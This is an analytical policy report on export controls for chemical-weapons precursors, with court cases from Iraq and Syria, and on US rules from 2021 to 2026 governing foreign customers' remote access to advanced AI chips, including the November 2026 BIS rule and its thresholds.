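JTA identified Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, as both NuKraft's European representative and its customer. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) records that he bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988. He supplied it to Iraq through companies in several countries. If he handled all four NuKraft shipments, Alcolac made roughly two-fifths of what he delivered.

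The Dutch appeal court found that van Anraat knew his deliveries were being used to make mustard gas and that Iraq was using the gas, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. He therefore had no need to check his customer, but the manufacturers and the officials who controlled their exports could usefully have checked him. His chain of companies made this harder, because a manufacturer might see only a trading firm in a country that raised no alarm.

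The Alcolac investigation led to his arrest in Italy in early 1989, and the United States requested his extradition. A Dutch court did not convict him of complicity in war crimes until December 2005. It sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Supreme Court then cut it by six months because the proceedings had taken so long. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide.

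### A familiar customer and a missing licence

Isopropanol, a common solvent that can also be used to make the nerve agent sarin, is not on the Australia Group's precursor list. In September 2013 the European Union began requiring a licence to export concentrated isopropanol to Syria. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) reported that three Belgian firms kept shipping it there without one. These exports involved no obvious front company. The New Arab put the total at 168 tonnes between 2014 and 2016, including exports to Lebanon.

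The firms said they did not know the rules had changed. The supplier, AAE Chemie, said it had traded with private companies in Syria for 20 years, and the firms described the buyers as makers of paint and varnish. They also claimed that customs officials had known about the exports, according to RNZ (2018). Ignorance of the rules was a weak excuse, because one of the three firms specialised in customs work. But their account of the buyers shows that a seller can deal with a paint company for years and still not know whether it passes some of its solvent to the government.

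Dutch authorities appear to have started the inquiry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Belgian firms prosecuted over Syria chemical exports*. The Belgian magazine *Knack* and Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, made the inquiry public in April 2018, using freedom of information requests and a UN trade database. If the exports were visible in trade statistics, Belgian customs could probably have found them much earlier by comparing export declarations with licences.

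An Antwerp court convicted all three firms in February 2019. According to Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), the firms had to pay €200,000 of their combined fines, and the rest was suspended. One manager received a four-month suspended sentence and another was sentenced to twelve months. The offence was exporting without a licence, so the convictions do not establish that any of the solvent went into a weapon.

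### Sales that never cross a border

Export controls don't cover domestic sales. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, was based in Japan, an Australia Group member, and bought chemicals through companies it controlled.

The European Union also regulates domestic sales of explosives precursors. Since February 2021, Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 has barred shops from selling certain chemicals above set concentrations to the general public, unless the buyer has a licence under a national scheme. A business may buy them, but the seller must ask for proof of identity, the nature of the business and the intended use, and keep the information for 18 months. For a regular customer, one check a year is enough unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones. Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of judging it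 suspicious. These rules require sellers to examine the buyer's purpose more closely than the American drug rules do, although sellers still rely heavily on what buyers declare.

### Whether the controls made these weapons rare

Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, credit export controls with helping to prevent catastrophes. The Australia Group's *Background Paper* is more careful, saying that the effect of the controls "cannot be established in an absolute manner" but that they raised the cost of chemical weapons by closing some sources and forcing buyers into less efficient methods. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, calls the group a cornerstone of efforts against these weapons. His best evidence is that most countries that have recently introduced export controls use some version of its lists, though this doesn't show how many weapons programmes the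 controls stopped.

Outsiders can hardly count the attempts that the controls prevented, because members keep their refusals confidential and a buyer who gives up before applying leaves no record. Successful evasion can also stay hidden. In May 2026 the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions and chemicals from Syria's former regime. The court cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because they include only evasion that was found and prosecuted.

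The rarity of chemical attacks is also weak evidence that precursor controls work. The 1925 ban on using chemical weapons, the later treaty with its inspections, and the fear of retaliation all discourage governments from using them, regardless of export controls.

The Dutch court's findings on Iraq are a better test because they trace one determined buyer's supply. Iraq's other suppliers of thiodiglycol had stopped by the end of 1984, and van Anraat's first shipment arrived towards the summer of 1985, so Iraq seems to have received none for several months. Van Anraat then delivered about 197 tonnes in 1985 alone, and the court found that Iraq depended on him completely from that year on. It attributed the other suppliers' withdrawal to growing international pressure, of which the new licences were only one part.

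This supports a more modest claim than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Pressure on exporters interrupted Iraq's supply and reduced it to a single source, but Iraq kept making mustard gas. American and Japanese officials could have stopped van Anraat's purchases at that point, and Iraq would have had to find a new supplier in the middle of a war. The 1995 American action against a few large drug-precursor suppliers, which had a strong but brief effect, took place in a similarly concentrated market.

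### The objection that the group is a suppliers' club

Developing countries have long complained that a group of mostly rich exporters decides in private what others may buy. During the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, non-aligned states argued that the treaty's promise of economic and technical cooperation ruled out such trade barriers. China has since taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Brockmann reports that no Australia Group member voted for any of them. But India abstained each time, and Kazakhstan voted for all three although it had pledged to follow the group's guidelines.

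The Australia Group replies that licensing barely changes the total volume of trade. It says the measures affect only the few countries that show signs of wanting these weapons or where terrorists might obtain the goods. It denies trying to favour its members' industries and argues that licences give companies the confidence to sell sensitive goods at all. Members can also point to a binding 2004 Security Council resolution that requires every country to maintain export controls. Brockmann adds that research has found signs of economic benefits for countries that adopt comprehensive controls, because exporters of advanced technology trust them more.

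A low number of refusals is reasonable evidence that the group does not block trade in general. But a lawful factory in a country under suspicion still faces delays and may lose the sale. Because members share their reasons only with one another, the factory's government has little chance to show that those reasons were wrong.

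## US rules on renting AI chips, 2021 to 2026

The US government first tried to make cloud companies identify their customers, much as banks do. That effort began in 2021 as a measure against hackers and appears never to have produced a binding rule. In November 2026 the government turned instead to export licences, which many governments use to control weapons precursors.

### Identity checks on foreign customers

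On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to address foreign hacking, not AI models. Hackers abroad were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving on before investigators could trace the attacks. The order directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records on them. It also let the department restrict accounts from particular countries or people.

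President Biden's AI order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report any foreign customer who was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote its own technical test, the rule was to cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP on a computing cluster above a minimum size.

The department combined the two orders in a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would have required US cloud companies to have a written programme for identifying foreign customers. They would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses, and identify the customer's beneficial owners. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had similar duties.

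The identity checks would have applied to rentals of any size, so a foreign customer renting one small server would have gone through the same process as one renting thousands of chips. Reports on AI training would have been required only for models of concern. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training one would have had 15 days to tell the department who the customer was and describe the training run, including its estimated compute and expected dates. The proposal left the technical definition of these models for later.

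Cloud companies and their trade groups objected mainly to the identity checks. Small providers, which often open accounts automatically within minutes, would have had to pay for verification systems. Companies also expected foreign customers to switch to non-US competitors that asked fewer questions. Privacy critics objected to how much personal data providers would hold on innocent customers, and to possible conflicts with European data protection law. Some doubted that the checks would stop hackers, who can use stolen identities.

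These objections apply less to the reports on AI training, because few customers train models near 10^26 FLOP. But a provider would still have had to know what its customer was training, and Heim and colleagues found that providers cannot reliably tell.

Biden left office without a final rule, and none appears to have followed. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the training reports. He left in place his own 2021 order, which provides the legal basis for identity checks.

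### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on dual-use goods, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to ship these chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

Those controls applied to the chips but not to their use over a network. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014. That opinion created the gap that Egan and Heim wanted to close.

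In August 2024, Reuters reporters read more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases and found examples of Chinese organisations renting access to restricted AI chips. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), through a Chinese intermediary, on an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which exporters could not ship to China without a licence. Amazon replied that it complied with US law. Export law did not forbid this kind of rental.

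At the $2 per chip-hour assumed in the earlier example, $28,000 buys 14,000 chip-hours. That is about one five-thousandth of what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs, so a threshold designed for the largest models would not have caught this customer. An identity check might have found only the intermediary. The reporters could identify the university because it had published its purchase, which a private company would have had no reason to do.

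BIS could already act in some cases of known dangerous use. In May 2025 it warned that its catch-all controls might apply to chips sold to a foreign cloud company if the seller knew that the company would use them to train models for Chinese customers and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. It still seems to have been before the Senate in mid-November, when Reuters reported that Chinese companies feared it was gaining momentum, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). The Cloud Security Act, a milder proposal from June 2026, would rely on cloud companies to report suspected misuse voluntarily. Voluntary reports may not reveal much, since American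 banks largely ignored even a compulsory reporting rule until regulators began to enforce it.

### Customer checks inside China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made customer checks a condition of some exports when it relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount sold for use in the United States. The company receiving the chips must also use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

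The law firm Pillsbury says the requirements include physical security for the chips as well as these procedures. Exporters must also give BIS a list of any intended remote users with ties to China or seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. A Chinese cloud company that buys these chips must therefore screen its own customers on behalf of the US government. American officials will struggle to check how well it does this, as they would to verify a foreign chemical buyer's end-user certificate.

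### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced its rule on remote access in a press release dated 15 November 2026 and filed the text for public inspection the next day. The Federal Register published the rule on 19 November, and it took effect that day. Reports give different dates because they refer to different steps. The rule is an "interim final rule", so it binds companies immediately, but BIS can revise it after public comments, which close on 19 January 2027.

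The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the Trump administration's new official term for AI. It also credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found this unprecedented.

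US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips.

#### What the rule controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still regulates the movement of chips, but it makes the need for a licence depend on who will use them over a network. The legal text is narrower than some summaries suggest, which describe the rule as treating remote access as an export.

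A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The most important of these countries is China, including Hong Kong. Others include Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so a middleman does not remove the need for a licence.

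If a data centre takes on such a customer after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change of use, even if they had no part in the original export. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

The rule depends on exports and on later transfers abroad, so it appears to leave out data centres in the United States. Wiley likewise concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it. A Chinese customer who rents chips in Virginia may therefore still not need a licence.

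#### The quantity that triggers a licence

BIS sets the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so:

- one H100 has a TPP of about 1,979 × 8 = 15,800;
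- the threshold equals 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 H100s;
- for the newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, it equals some 333 chips.

760 chips is a small number by the standards of AI training. At the speed assumed in the earlier worked example, they would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Garcia Herrero says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

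A low threshold makes it harder to split up a large order. The customer in the earlier example could keep the 29,000-chip run below a 10^26 threshold by using a few providers, but would have to spread the same chips over at least 39 separate data centres to stay below the BIS threshold. Renting for a shorter time would not help, because TPP measures capacity, not accumulated use.

The rule counts "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A customer with a smaller project could still rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated companies. If the customer connected the two sites itself, the sites might count as linked, but neither company would necessarily know about the connection.

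#### What a data centre must find out

BIS requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. The 2024 proposal would have required checks for beneficial owners. The new rule depends mainly on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a data centre has to trace ownership up to that parent.

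A Malaysian data centre might want to lease 1,000 H100s to a local software company. At 15.8 million TPP, the lease would be above the threshold. The data centre would need a licence if the software company belonged to a holding company in Singapore whose parent was in Shanghai. But if the holding company's owners were Singaporeans secretly acting for a Chinese company, the data centre would not learn this from the register.

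A data centre operator cannot protect itself by asking no questions, because US export law treats a company as knowing a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. Export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years, compared with two years under the US rules on drug precursors.

#### Countries, exceptions and deadlines

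The rule separately requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal and can add other countries to the list. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

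BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems" from the licence requirement for remote access. Online shops and social media companies use this software to choose what each person sees, and BIS says it does not pose the same threat to national security. To rely on this exemption, a data centre has to know what its customer is running. Since recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, the data centre may have little evidence besides the customer's word.

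Data centres that served the listed companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Chips already in transit had about a month to arrive. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories must make on chip design companies, and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025 to create a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the government never enforced it.

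### First effects and criticism

Chinese companies began to respond before the rule came out. According to Bot Mutiny, Reuters reported on 12 November, citing three unnamed sources, that they were trying to reserve Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. One major Chinese cloud company had discussed whether to secure capacity abroad, and smaller AI developers were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia. Any deal above the threshold will now need a licence by February.

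The research firm SemiAnalysis published the first estimates of the rule's cost on 4 December. It counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It also reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks had put related loans on hold. Two weeks is too short to tell how much of this business is permanently lost, since some may resume once BIS grants licences.

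Garcia Herrero writes that Southeast Asia is particularly exposed because Chinese companies dominate its market for rented computing power. She expects lenders to the region's data centres to lose out along with Chinese AI companies.

SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese developers may move their training to China and run finished models abroad. It also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is around a million chips. Customer checks at foreign data centres do not affect chips already in China, though the new licences for five countries may slow further smuggling.

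The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks several claims BIS makes in the rule, about data centres that served Chinese companies before November 2026, are open to legal challenge. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 gave operators good reason to think that renting to those companies was lawful. The firm also advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

### Nationality, quantity and danger

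Under the November rule, whether a customer needs a licence depends on nationality and quantity, and hardly at all on the danger of what the customer trains. BIS justifies the rule by citing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But a Chinese company that wants 800 H100s to develop translation software needs a licence, while an American company can train the most capable model in the world without one.

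| | Egan and Heim (2023) | Proposed rule (January 2024) | BIS rule (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check | Compute providers | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters and data centres abroad |
| Which customers | All above the threshold | Foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| Quantity | Compute used for the largest models | None for identity checks; large AI models for training reports | 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s |
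| Main consequence | Records, and reports on high-risk customers | Identity records and training reports | A licence before access |

Outside the United States, the rule closes much of the gap that concerned Egan and Heim. They also wanted the government to know who is building the most capable models, but the rule does almost nothing to help with that because it requires no reports on American developers or on customers from countries such as Britain and Japan.

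One practical reason to select customers this way is that a data centre can investigate where a company's parent is based, but cannot reliably judge how dangerous an unfinished model will be. The drawback is that many harmless projects need a licence and some dangerous ones do not.

BIS will review applications case by case and can still consider how dangerous each project is. It could approve harmless projects and require the data centre to report usage, which would come close to the metered access that Egan and Heim preferred to a ban on Chinese customers. If it refuses nearly every application, the rule will amount to the kind of ban they opposed, at least for data centres abroad.
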